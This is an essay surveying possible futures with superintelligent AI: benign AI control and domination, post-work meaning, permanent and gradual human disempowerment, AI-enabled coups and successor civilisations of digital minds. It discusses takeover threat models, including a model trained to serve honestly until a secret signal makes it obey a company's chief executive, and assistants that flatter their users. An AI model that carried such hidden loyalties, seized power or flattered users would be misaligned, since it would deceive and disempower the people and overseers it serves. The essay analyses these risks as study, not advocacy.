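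Some republicans (followers of this tradition) think power stops being arbitrary when publicly known rules reliably control it. A constitution might then be enough, if it really bound the machine. If the machine obeys the text only because it currently wants to, it is still free to stop. If its builders somehow made it incapable of wanting to break the text, the limit would be more like a law of nature. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online post about humanity's likely future, points out that physics completely governs every human movement yet coerces nobody. Sparrow wonders whether a machine with such fixed desires would count as an agent at all. Luck answers that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents.

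Even a perfectly obedient machine would have to use judgement in cases its written rules didn't cover. Human officials have to do this too, and the usual republican remedy is to let citizens contest their decisions. Officials must give reasons, everyone must have a chance to object, and an impartial body must hear the objections. A superintelligence could give reasons for anything it did, but it might argue so well that nobody on the impartial body could tell good reasons from bad ones.

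Other republicans think that the people affected must control the power themselves, and that rules alone aren't enough. They would reject a constitution that nobody could amend, even if the machine followed it faithfully.

A right of exit works differently, by making people less dependent. An employer has less power over workers who can easily find other jobs. But if one superintelligence has final power over the whole world, emigrants can only go where it lets them. The right would be worth much more if several superintelligences governed separate territories and accepted one another's emigrants.

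Letting people dismiss the machine whenever they chose would answer the complaint, because they would then stand to it as Andrea stands to Bob. But final power would belong to the people, so this would be human rule with the help of a very capable machine. It would also lose one of the attractions of benign control, since a majority that wanted a war could dismiss the machine that was preventing it. Benign control therefore seems to require some domination. Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree, however, so a narrow mandate, an amendable text and rival places to live could all make people freer.

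### When effort stops being useful

The complaint that effort would be pointless needs a different answer. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for if AI went well and no practical purpose required human effort any longer, a condition he calls "post-instrumental".

Losing paid work is the easier problem to solve. John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that people would become four to eight times richer and would scarcely need to work. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom estimates that we work perhaps 25% less and have used most of the gains to buy more. Growth can't satisfy some of this demand because it is competitive, as when two billionaires each want the longest yacht in the world. But wanting more money wouldn't keep people in work if AI did nearly every job better and more cheaply, because hardly anyone would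 pay for human labour. Bostrom thinks a society could cope by teaching people to enjoy hobbies, art, nature, sport and conversation.

Bostrom calls the loss of work "shallow redundancy". In "deep redundancy", technology also takes away the practical reasons for most leisure pursuits. Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia* gives two of the book's examples. Someone who jogs to keep fit could have tiny robots condition her body while she slept, and someone who studies to gain a skill could have AI edit it directly into his brain. Parents might also lose the practical reasons to bring up their children themselves. Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* quotes Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligent carer could be so good that parents would slightly harm their children by looking after them personally.

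In each case, people do something to get a result that a machine can provide with less trouble. This reasoning doesn't apply to activities that people value for their own sake, or to results that depend on who produces them. Bostrom looks for surviving values mainly among these exceptions.

He begins with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly and which may be the most important value. People could combine it with appreciating beauty or understanding deep truths, so that they enjoy something worthwhile. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers already do when they try to get the ball into the hole using only clubs, though they could put it there by hand.

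Some purposes would come from other people. If a couple want their friend to write a wedding speech himself, a better speech by an AI won't satisfy them. Many traditions likewise continue only if people take part in person. Bostrom also expects subtler values to matter more, such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. He compares them to stars, which are always there but hidden by daylight.

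Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, asks whether these answers would satisfy increasingly demanding people. Someone who insists on making a difference could climb Everest after arranging for a friend to be sad if she didn't, but Alexander finds this gimmicky. He also doubts that sport would stay interesting. If a computer could predict from people's genes and training exactly how much each would lift in two years, there would be little left to learn from a weightlifting contest.

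Alexander prefers an idea the book mentions only briefly: setting aside zones where the machines don't help. A climber who falls into a crevasse there really dies. But she might change her mind after falling and beg for rescue, so someone has to decide beforehand whether to honour her plea. Under benign control, the superintelligence would have the last word on that, so the danger would be real only because it had agreed not to intervene.

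It's also unclear whether such lives would be meaningful. Hammerton explains that on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people in a post-instrumental world could no longer do. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't defend his own theory of meaning against its rivals and never works out how much pleasure and beauty would make up for a given loss of meaning. Without that, Bostrom can reasonably hope that these lives would be good, but he hasn't shown it.

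The purposes people give one another seem the most secure, because a speech by an AI would not be a friend's own, however good machines become. But these purposes would still depend on people continuing to want things from one another. Bostrom expects AI companions to become better company than many humans, and he isn't sure that a generation that grew up with them would see anything wrong with preferring them.

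### The experience machine and virtual worlds

The best-known argument against a life of pure pleasure is in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines a machine that can give people any experience they like. They would float in a tank with electrodes on their brains, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. He thought we would have good reason not to plug in for life, because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, and because the machine would limit us to a reality no deeper than what people can make.

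People's reluctance to plug into Nozick's experience machine may partly be attachment to the life they already have. A woman who learned that she had spent forty years in the machine, and that her marriage was part of the program, might well choose to return to it. Her choice would make people's first reactions to the example weaker evidence about what they value, though it wouldn't prove Nozick wrong.

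Nozick also describes a "result machine", which brings about in the real world whatever its user would have brought about. The results are real, but he still found such machines disturbing because they would live our lives for us. A benign superintelligence would resemble the result machine more than the tank. If it cured a disease that a researcher had spent her career on, it would take over her life's work. But people with the disease would have a much stronger complaint than hers if it held back the cure so that she could find it herself.

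The legal scholar John Danaher is more enthusiastic about leaving work and parts of reality behind. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that the end of work could be good, since most people find work miserable. He makes a detailed case for people trying to stay useful by becoming cyborgs, but he sees serious limits to this and prefers a "virtual utopia" in which people invent games and explore virtual worlds. According to Vector's review of the book, he expects such a society to preserve human agency, allow many different ways of life and keep a meaningful connection to the world outside. He also claims that much of what we call reality is already virtual. A chess title, for instance, exists only because people agree on the rules.

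Nozick's objection applies only partly to Danaher's proposal. Someone who beats a friend at chess on a screen has really won, whereas the program in Nozick's experience machine could simulate both the opponent and the victory. A virtual world shared with other people, in which players can fail, would still let them do things and become better at them. It would do less for anyone who wants to affect the world outside the game. It could make leisure richer, but it would not make anyone less dominated, because its inhabitants would be at the mercy of whoever ran the computers.

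### Life in the Culture

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* (1987), are probably the best-known fictional picture of benign control. The Culture is a vast civilisation in space whose superintelligent machines, called Minds, run almost everything. Its human citizens have no money and hardly any laws. They live for centuries, change sex when they like and produce drugs in their own glands. The Minds interfere very little. A murderer, for example, goes free, but a drone follows him to make sure he doesn't kill again.

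The citizens have some protection against domination. They vote on important questions, and when the Culture goes to war, a faction that opposes the war breaks away and the rest let it go. But they couldn't stop the Minds from taking these rights back. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a drone blackmails Gurgeh, a bored champion, into a mission against a cruel empire, and the Culture's own agents turn out to be behind the blackmail. The mission benefits both Gurgeh and the empire's victims, but on Pettit's theory Gurgeh is still dominated.

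Banks deals with pointless effort in *Look to Windward* (2000). A composer asks a Mind whether it could write music just like his, and it says it could. It compares him to climbers who struggle up a mountain and find that other people have flown to the top for a picnic. The climbers knew about the aircraft when they set out. They have what Bostrom calls an artificial purpose, and most of the Culture's citizens seem content with that kind of purpose. Banks also writes that the one desire the Culture can't satisfy from within is the wish not to feel useless. Some of its people, and the Minds themselves, satisfy it by trying to improve less fortunate civilisations.

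The novels assume away most of the difficulties discussed so far. Banks made the Minds benevolent, and they stay benevolent while designing their own successors. They enjoy having humans around even though they hardly need them. There are also many Minds, which watch one another, so the Culture is less centralised than a world under a single superintelligence. Neighbouring civilisations give dissatisfied citizens somewhere to go and provide useful work for those who want it. A superintelligence that had solved every problem within its reach could offer neither. The novels are therefore good evidence that readers can find such a life attractive, but not that anyone could build it.

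### Permanent disempowerment

In the Culture, the Minds share their wealth with people and seem to care about much the same things. AI systems might instead treat humanity well but use almost everything else for their own purposes. In this future, called permanent disempowerment, people live good lives on a tiny share of the resources available to civilisation and never have any say over the rest.

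*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that benign control is a likely outcome if companies soon build AI systems that can develop technology without human help. The farming industry makes animals suffer because it gets something out of them, but a superintelligence would have no use for people and so no such reason to harm them. Keeping people alive would also take very few of its resources, so even a slight concern for human welfare, perhaps picked up from training on human writing, might be enough for it to do so. The post compares this to how we would probably be reluctant to let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if we could save it with almost no effort.

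Readers of the post questioned how stable this would be. One argued that if the machines cared slightly less, they would use the resources for something else and humanity would die out, while if they cared slightly more, they would share real power. Another pointed out that leaving the Earth its sunlight would take no larger a share of a superintelligence's resources than a couple of dollars would take of a billionaire's wealth, and that billionaires don't give a couple of dollars to everyone who wants them. The reply was that humanity is a much more noticeable cause than one stranger, and that people do spend money to save endangered species. These objections make good treatment less certain than the post's title suggests, but they don't affect whether that treatment would be good enough.

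The first argument for calling it a catastrophe is the size of the loss. According to the post, about 4 billion galaxies are within reach. If each has roughly 100 billion stars, a humanity that kept only the Sun would have one star in 400 billion billion. People could never grow into minds as powerful as the ruling AI systems because they wouldn't have enough matter. In the very distant future, as usable energy ran out everywhere, their small share would shrink further and limit how long they could live. They also couldn't object effectively if the AI systems filled the other galaxies with something worthless or cruel.

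The post adds that people could avoid this loss by waiting. If humanity paused for a thousand years and then built superintelligence safely, it might keep far more, and the delay would be very short compared with the billions of years over which galaxies drift out of reach. A long pause might fail, but the post argues that a world able to enforce one could probably handle its other man-made dangers too.

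The delay would harm people alive today, since many of them would die before AI could extend their lives. The post argues that they could have their bodies frozen for later revival, and infers from how few people choose this that they don't care much about living longer. This is a poor inference, because people can have other reasons to reject freezing. One reader rejects it because he doubts that the revived person would be him and doesn't trust anyone to keep the freezers running through a crisis.

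One argument for calling permanent disempowerment a success is that people could live very well, even with only one star. If eight billion people shared all the Sun's energy equally, each would have more than 2,000 times as much as the whole of humanity uses now. Somebody who wants good health, close friends, children and interesting things to do would gain little from having other stars or galaxies as well. The AI systems might also do something valuable with those. And nobody would lose anything they had owned, although their descendants might have used the resources that went to the AI systems.

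The two sides can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a future with twice the resources would be about twice as good. If it would, permanent disempowerment destroys almost all of humanity's long-term potential and is an existential catastrophe, even if everyone enjoys it. If a good life for everyone is most of what matters, the same outcome is close to a complete success. Bostrom, who helped to define existential risk, says in the Clearer Thinking interview that AI makes it hard to decide what counts as an existential catastrophe, because its possible outcomes lie along a spectrum.

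Even the claim that humanity would be well treated depends on whether "humanity" means the people alive today or human civilisation. One commenter defending the post's argument accepted that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could let everyone now alive die and rebuild humanity later from genetic data and internet archives.

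## Can society fail people while its AI systems do as they are told?

People could lose control of their society even if every AI system followed its instructions. Each system would work for somebody, such as a bank or a president, and perhaps nobody would have told any system to look after people in general. The loss of control could happen slowly, as firms and governments stop needing people and stop serving them, or quickly, if a few people use obedient AI systems to seize the state.

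*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts the dangers of AI by cause. Besides misalignment, it lists misuse, which is deliberate harm by people, and systemic risks, which come from how AI fits into a whole economy or political order. A coup would be misuse, while the slow decline is a systemic risk, which can cause harm even if no single system behaves badly.

### How people lose their usefulness

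The slow route takes its usual name from *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises such scenarios, credits the 2025 paper with introducing the concept as a contrast to a sudden loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to run them.

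Competition between firms could make people poor even if nobody wants that. Suppose a haulage firm replaces its drivers and planners with AI that costs half as much. Its rivals have to do the same or charge more and lose customers, even if their owners would rather keep their staff. Once this has happened in most trades, few people earn a wage. Firms then have less reason to make what ordinary people buy, and more reason to spend on chips, power stations and other things that make AI systems more productive.

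Governments depend on people in similar ways. Much of their tax revenue comes from wages, and they need soldiers, police and clerks who will carry out orders. People can strike, refuse to pay taxes or refuse to shoot, so rulers have had practical reasons to keep them fairly content. A government that got its revenue from a few AI companies and its security from machines could withstand a general strike. Elections might continue, but ministers who ignored the results would risk much less. Some writers call this the "intelligence curse", by analogy with governments that get their money from oil and neglect their citizens.

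Culture is a less obvious case. People have always made the songs, sermons and news, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique of the paper, agrees that the need to keep people alive and productive has kept cultures within limits. Those limits would disappear once human labour no longer mattered. A movement that wanted fewer people, or none, could then have AI systems produce as much material as it needed, and it wouldn't be short of workers if it succeeded.

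A loss in one of these areas makes losses in the others more likely. Imagine a country where automation halves the revenue from taxes on wages within ten years, and five AI companies come to provide most of the government's income. When they ask for first claim on the national grid's electricity, the government can't afford to refuse. Household electricity becomes expensive, and people start to organise against the deal. But they get their news from the same companies' assistants, which present the deal as a patriotic necessity, and the government uses its own AI to find out which arguments calm people down. With every AI system working as instructed, the protests fade, the companies get their electricity, and the next round of automation is cheaper.

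Large organisations have neglected people's interests for centuries. But until now they have needed many people healthy and willing enough to run them, which gave those people bargaining power.

According to *Why do we need social singularity?*, accounts of gradual disempowerment assume, openly or not, that AI keeps improving while people lose power. But if millions of people lost their pay within a few years, riots, bans or a slump in demand could halt AI development while people still had enough power to change course. The argument holds only if people lose power slowly enough to avoid a backlash or governments are strong enough to survive one.

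### Who would own the machines?

The economic part of the argument has a gap, because people who lose their wages don't necessarily lose their property, and AI companies will still have owners. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human by default. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among growing numbers of them might push their pay down to what it costs to run them, and governments could tax anything they earned above that. Human owners could also have AI invest their money, and as rich customers they would still influence which films and AI companions sold well.

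This is a good answer to the claim that everybody would lose power, but most people still could. A family with no shares gains nothing from a boom in AI shares unless a government that no longer needs the family chooses to pay it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts this, and finds the argument for gradual disempowerment much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose power to a small elite without anyone plotting it. It guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. The figure comes from self-described rough notes, so it shows only which outcomes one careful critic thinks more likely.

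The same critic argues that handing decisions to AI is not always a loss, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might get them more of what they want than deciding for themselves would. People can also delegate a decision without losing control of their lives, as a patient does when she lets a surgeon operate on her.

### Coups with obedient machines

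A small group might also take power on purpose. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analyse this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) summarises. The simplest method is to make AI systems loyal to a leader instead of an institution. A president who orders human troops to close parliament needs thousands of officers, pilots and drivers to obey. If the army consists largely of machines that are personally loyal to the president, one order may be enough.

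The loyalty could also be secret. For example, engineers at a company that supplies several ministries might train a model to serve every customer honestly until it receives a certain signal, and then obey the company's chief executive. If no test could detect this, officials might install the model throughout the government and rely on it for years.

A few people might be able to stage a coup even without disloyal software, if they alone had access to systems that far outclass everyone else's at strategy, cyber-warfare or weapons development. A dozen executives who commanded the equivalent of a million expert hackers might disable a government's defences before the public knew that anyone had such abilities.

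A company could also come to rule without a coup. Forethought suggests that the project in control of superintelligence might "organically evolve into something akin to a world government". Its managers would have to decide whose orders the system follows, and the most obvious choice is the project's own board. If superintelligent labour soon made up more than 99% of the economy, the board's decisions could matter more than any parliament's. The board could choose whether to give that power back.

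Slow disempowerment would make a coup easier. Strikes, crowds and mutinies have defeated plotters in the past, but they work only when a new regime needs its workers and soldiers. Forethought thinks that even democratic countries could well become autocratic once human labour has no economic or military use. A coup is easier to recognise than a slow decline because it usually breaks a law, and if it fails, there are particular people to arrest. The earlier discussion of lock-in covers how a new regime might make itself permanent.

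### Would honest advisers be enough?

If AI systems do what people ask, people can ask them to warn them if society is starting to fail them. Forethought suggests giving citizens superintelligent advisers who could tell them how to keep power democratically distributed. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* applies the same idea to the people who control the leading states and AI companies, who number only in the dozens. Truthful assistants would tell these leaders if their present course would end with them losing power. The leaders are also few enough to negotiate, and because they would deal with one another repeatedly, anyone who broke an agreement could expect the others to retaliate. A president who heard all this would seem to have little reason to stay on the same course.

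Defenders of the argument reply that those who heed the warning will fall behind competitors who don't. Suppose two rival blocs start out equally strong. One tells its AI systems to make the bloc as powerful as possible. The other gives the same instruction but insists that people stay in charge. If human control slows the second bloc down, the first will pull ahead, and people will lose power in both.

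How far the cautious bloc falls behind depends on whether human control slows its growth once or every year. In an invented example, the two blocs start with equal output, and the reckless bloc grows by 20% a year. If the cautious bloc gives up one year's growth while its engineers make sure that its systems will always defer to people, and then also grows by 20% a year, it permanently keeps about 45% of their combined output. If human oversight instead holds its growth to 18% every year, its share falls to 30% after fifty years and 3% after two hundred.

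Critics argue that an aligned AI could run factories and armies as ruthlessly as any rival's AI while people kept the right to decide what to do with the proceeds. They expect providing for people to take resources only when those proceeds are spent. Even then, they argue, keeping everyone alive would take only a tiny part of a much larger economy. This seems correct if people can stop making everyday decisions for decades and still take charge when something important comes up.

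Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that institutions that see human deliberation as an expensive delay will cut it out, and then lose the experts who could have challenged the machines' recommendations. In Sahoo's simulations, the human capacity to govern declines beyond recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions. The argument is plausible because people lose skills they never use, but the timelines deserve little weight because no institution of this kind exists to check them against.

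People might also prefer not to hear the truth. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes its strongest case against its own conclusion by imagining about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs and hundreds of firms that adapt models for sale. In this scenario, assistants that flatter their users sell well. Customers adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing, such as that AI systems are entitled to pursue their own preferences, or that nobody need care what happens in twenty years. A minority still buys truthful assistants, but everyone else takes the minority's warnings as an attack. The minority also tends to start fewer AI companies, because it disapproves of them, so its share of wealth shrinks.

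The systems in this scenario are somewhat misaligned, though they don't seek power. The critic doubts that this partial misalignment would last, since millions of AI researchers thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people would be working on alignment for years. But much of the scenario could happen with aligned systems too. For example, an assistant that keeps its user hooked may be doing what the company that sells it intends.

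Even an AI adviser loyal to its user may face much stronger opposition. Today a person who sues a large company can sometimes outwit it, because human brains do the thinking on both sides. If success depended on how much computing power each side could buy, the company would have a lasting advantage. Its many AI systems would also share one goal, while a million citizens' advisers would each work for a different person.

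Honest advisers would therefore help people who already have power the most. A head of state who learns that he is about to lose control can order a change of policy, but a citizen who learns the same thing may have no way to act on it, because she has no labour to withhold and no soldiers to persuade.

### When would a stronger power leave people prosperous?

Economists have long studied rulers whose subjects can't punish them. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies their work, including a model from Mancur Olson's work on predatory governments, to a superintelligence that doesn't care about people and wants their zinc, for example to make paperclips. The same reasoning can also apply to a human dictator with an AI army.

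| What people can do | Why the AI might hold back | What it then does | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish theft | It could lose money, electricity or computing power | Buys the zinc | Punishment costs people less than the theft would |
| Move to a rival AI's territory | They would take their future output with them | Takes a limited share | The AI cares enough about later income, and the rival takes less than everything |
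| Neither | People who lose everything stop producing much | Taxes them | The AI cares enough about later income |
| Produce only what they need themselves, when the AI has just one chance to take anything | There is hardly anything to steal | Pays in advance for future zinc | The AI is patient enough to wait for delivery |

When people can neither punish the AI nor leave, it compares two plans. It can take everything now, for a gain of *S*, and get only *s* in each later period because people have little reason to work. Or it can tax them and get *T* in every period. If δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much it values a gain in the next period relative to the same gain now, taxing is at least as good when

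*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

If *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 5, then δ must be at least 70/95, or about 0.74. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, because it could have backups and no natural lifespan. Some researchers have proposed, as a safety measure, designing AI systems to care only about the short term. If Thompson is right, this could make a powerful system more inclined to plunder.

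The result depends on people producing something that the AI can't get more cheaply without them. Thompson defends this with comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better than people at mining zinc, its computing power might be worth more in interstellar engineering, so it would leave the mining to them. But people also take up land and energy that robots could use. Suppose the AI could earn 40 in each later period instead of 5 by removing people and running the same mines with robots. The threshold for δ would then be 70/60, and since δ can't exceed 1, even the most patient AI would get rid of the people. In this model, therefore, nothing protects people once they cost more than they produce, which is the situation that gradual disempowerment describes.

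Advance payment has the same weakness, because an AI that can do without human zinc has no reason to pay for it. As long as the AI wants the zinc, people get their best possible payoff in this model, although Thompson presents the setting as the bleakest of the four. That result also depends on leaving out forced labour, since the AI can only trade with people, steal from them or ignore them. Thompson acknowledges that slavery fits the taxation model. A patient slave owner would leave people with enough to remain productive, but they could still be far from prosperous.

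A 2018 model by Gans, which Thompson cites, describes a different restraint. A paperclip-making AI might need other AIs to acquire resources for it, and it may hold back because it can't be sure of controlling them. This restraint doesn't depend on human labour, so it could survive full automation, but it would disappear if the AI learned to align the other AIs. A society that had automated all work and solved alignment would have removed the restraints in both models, leaving most people to rely on the law and the goodwill of whoever instructed the AIs.

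### Telling disempowerment from automation

Automation disempowers people when they can no longer change an arrangement that has stopped suiting them. Machines took over most farm work in rich countries without doing this, since the farm workers' descendants can still vote out a government. If a city council lets an AI system plan its bus routes and passengers hate the result, the council can restore the old routes. But it may be unable to if it has dismissed everyone who understood the bus network, if the AI's supplier pays most of the city's taxes, and if residents hear about alternatives only from the supplier's assistant.

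Job losses alone are therefore a poor measure. A country with hardly any paid work could keep firm control of its machines, for instance by owning them publicly and electing the people who direct them. Better measures would be how much of a government's revenue still comes from ordinary people, how long its offices could run with the AI switched off, and whether policy follows voters when they disagree with the largest owners of AI.

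People already delegate some work to AI agents. Thompson quotes OpenAI as saying in 2025 that its employees had been able to hand "repetitive, well-scoped tasks", such as writing software tests, to its coding agent Codex. Anthropic claimed the same year that its coding agent, Claude Code, could work continuously for several hours. Both companies were describing their own products, and neither statement shows whether staff could still do the delegated work themselves or how much they would lose by taking it back.

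## How could a successor civilisation replace humanity?

In a successor civilisation, other minds are in charge, and humans are a small minority or extinct. A misaligned society, by contrast, still formally belongs to people. People disagree about whether a successor civilisation would be bad. It could replace humanity through conquest, deliberate handover, gradual changes in people themselves, or the growth of AI populations until humans hardly matter.

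### Four routes

A successor civilisation might conquer humanity without much fighting. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests that rivals may be more likely to race to grow until one has overwhelming military strength than to attack immediately. A fast-growing population of robots and digital minds that claimed resources in space could soon dwarf any society that stayed on Earth, and could then easily coerce it. Digital societies would also be tempting targets for one another, because an invader could delete a country's digital minds and run its own on the same computers, whereas massacring a human population destroys the country's economy.

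In a deliberate handover, people give up power because they think their successors deserve it or would use it better. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) describe an argument that could lead to such a handover. Digital minds might get far more well-being than people from the same resources. They could need fewer resources to stay alive, live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, and enjoy pleasures that don't fade with boredom. A simple utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, would then give them everything and let humanity die out once people were no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom don't recommend this, but a government or company that accepted the argument might act on it.

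People could also become their own successors. A woman might replace part of her failing memory with an implant at seventy and move her whole mind into a computer at ninety. Her great-grandchildren might start life as software, with senses and emotions she never had. Bostrom and Shulman think that an accurate enough emulation of a brain would be conscious, and that the person would survive the move much as people survive a coma. If so, biological humanity could disappear without anybody dying. If they're wrong, everyone who moves into a computer dies without their family noticing.

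The last route is for digital minds to outnumber humans through copying alone. A human takes nine months to be born and many years to grow up, whereas a copied digital mind can start work as an adult within moments. As long as each new mind earns enough to pay for its hardware, someone has a reason to make another. Humans could become one in a million people even if they kept living as they do now.

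One route can lead to another. For instance, a law that let uploaded grandparents keep their citizenship might also give citizenship to minds that can copy themselves a thousand times.

### Hanson's economy of copied minds

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the copying route in detail. He calls brain emulations "ems" and expects them to arrive in the next century or so. According to Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he thinks a few hundred people, or perhaps a thousand, would supply all the minds an em economy needed. Each would become the ancestor of a clan of billions or even trillions. Most ems would be temporary copies, deleted after a short task.

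Wages would fall because ems are easy to copy. Suppose an em costs $1 an hour to run and its work sells for $30 an hour (both figures are invented). Anyone with spare hardware can make money by running another copy, and people will keep adding copies until the work sells for little more than $1 an hour, which no human could live on. In the book, Hanson expects humans to live comfortably on the margins of em society, off capital that grows very fast.

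A government could set a minimum wage for ems. Hanson told Gizmodo that places with a minimum wage would be at a disadvantage against places without one, and that employers would evade the law by running hidden copies. Enforcement would have to be harsher the further the legal wage rose above the natural one.

He bases his growth forecast on history. In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), he argues that the world economy grew at a steady pace in each of the foraging, farming and industrial ages, and that each new age began with a sudden jump to growth more than a hundred times faster. Another such jump would make the economy double every month or faster. There have been only two such jumps, so they are weak evidence for a third.

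A critic writing on Econlib (2016) thinks Hanson's ems are too much like ordinary people, because employers who can choose which humans to copy would pick the most "robot-like", humble workaholics with hardly any private life. This is a strong objection, since choosing a thousand people out of eight billion leaves room for very unusual ones. Competition could therefore change what minds are like from the first day, rather than through small differences that add up over generations. Today's developers train AI systems instead of scanning brains, which gives them even more freedom to choose a worker's character.

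### Outgrowing everyone else

A small group can come to own most of the world without taking anything from anyone. As an illustration, suppose that digital minds begin with 0.1% of all resources and that their holdings grow 5 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, compounded continuously. Everyone else starts with 999 times as much, so after *t* years the digital minds' share is

*s*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + 999*e*<sup>−0.05*t*</sup>).

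The share reaches half when *e*<sup>0.05*t*</sup> = 999, which gives *t* = ln(999)/0.05, or about 138 years.

| Years | Digital minds' share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 138 | 50% |
| 200 | 96% |
| 276 | 99.9% |

For the first fifty years, few people would have reason to worry. They might not worry later either, because they could be getting richer the whole time. If everyone else's holdings grew by 2% a year, they would be about sixteen times their starting size by the time the digital minds owned as much.

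The starting share matters surprisingly little. A group that began with 0.01% would take 184 years to reach half, only 46 years longer than one that began with 0.1%. Halving the growth advantage of the group that began with 0.1% would add 138 years. At the speed Hanson imagines, with the digital economy doubling every month and the rest every fifteen years, the digital economy would grow from 0.1% to half of the total in about ten months.

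The example assumes that the advantage never shrinks, which is a strong assumption over a century. Slower groups might copy the faster group's methods or invest in its companies, and no group can sustain exponential growth once the nearby resources are taken. Hanson's humans would be partly protected because their savings would be invested in the em economy. But they would be living off those savings, so their share would still fall if the ems reinvested a larger part of their income.

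### How equal votes could transfer power

Copying could shift political power even faster. A democracy of ten million human voters might give the vote to digital minds. If one of these minds copied itself every month, and every copy did the same, the copies would outnumber the human voters within two years. Even if every copy were a law-abiding adult that paid for its own hardware, they could use their majority to rewrite the tax system and the property laws on which the humans' income depends.

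Shulman and Bostrom point out that two widely accepted principles, political equality and the freedom to reproduce, are enough to produce this result without anyone cheating. A universal basic income would have the same problem. If every digital mind could claim an equal payment, the money would soon run out unless the payment fell below what a human needs to live. If the state instead spent each dollar where it extended life the most, it might fund another year for a digital mind before another day for a human.

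An online post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the paper conflates individuals who have unusually strong claims with large numbers of individuals who have ordinary ones. This is a reasonable objection to the paper's case for unusually strong individual claims, but large numbers of digital minds with ordinary claims could still outvote humans in an election.

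Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a digital mind that copies itself might have to share its single vote with the copies. A state could also limit reproduction by quota, or make would-be creators put up enough money to meet their offspring's needs. They defend such rules by imagining that humans could turn garden debris into a baby every few minutes. Societies would surely restrict this, so similar limits on the reproduction of digital minds needn't reflect prejudice against machines.

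Sharing a vote seems fair when a mind has just been copied, but less so later. After fifty years apart, two copies might have different friends, jobs and opinions, yet each would still have half a vote. The rule also doesn't cover newly designed minds that aren't copies of anyone. A human billionaire could order ten million of them, all different and all sure to support his party. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either regulate their creation or give up one person, one vote in its present form. Otherwise, power would go to whoever could pay for the most voters, who might well be a human.

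### What competition would select for

If many kinds of digital mind compete, the ones that take over may be very different from the ones people first made. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argues that competition could favour beings that drop whatever doesn't help them grow. A mind that spends part of its income on music, for example, has less left for new hardware. If this slowed its growth by only one percentage point a year, rivals that spent nothing on music could go from 0.1% of all resources to half in about 690 years.

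Bostrom describes two ways this could happen. In one, uploaded people replace parts of their minds with standard modules that work better. They might start with arithmetic and end with planning, until nobody in a thriving economy was conscious. In the other, minds stay conscious but do nothing except work. He suggests that humour, art, dancing and play may have evolved partly as ways to show off ability. Minds whose abilities could be inspected directly would not need such displays.

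He presents these as possibilities, and much depends on whether consciousness and enjoyment are a competitive disadvantage. In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) calls it an open question whether any intelligent agent that models itself and the world would be conscious. If so, competition couldn't remove consciousness without also removing the intelligence. He is less hopeful about pleasure. Kindness to the weak seems even less secure to him, because cooperation is most useful with partners who have something to offer. He worries more generally that when competition rewards only one of two things that usually go together, such as power and goodness, it tends to produce that one without the other.

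Hanson, Bostrom and Carlsmith differ in what they assume competition can change. Hanson's ems are whole copies of people, so they keep human habits, including religious attitudes like those of farming societies. Bostrom lets minds remove and replace their own parts. Carlsmith considers any possible values, including those of "locusts", his term for agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as they can. The more competition can change, the less reason there is to expect anything human to survive. Hanson's world could therefore be an early stage of the one that worries Bostrom.

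### Copying the best strategy

A good reply to the selection argument is that the music lover can wait to spend money on music. She could work and invest exactly as her rivals do, keep her share of the world's resources, and build her concert halls once the competition is over.

Mathematicians use a similar idea to show that in certain games the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could "steal" it. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, applies the idea to competition with AI systems that have different values. In Carlsmith's version, a utilitarian competes with a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. Both gather resources equally ruthlessly and differ only in what they finally make with them. If everyone can do this, competition favours patience and skill but doesn't change the mix of values. People who start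 with 99% of all resources could expect to end with about 99%.

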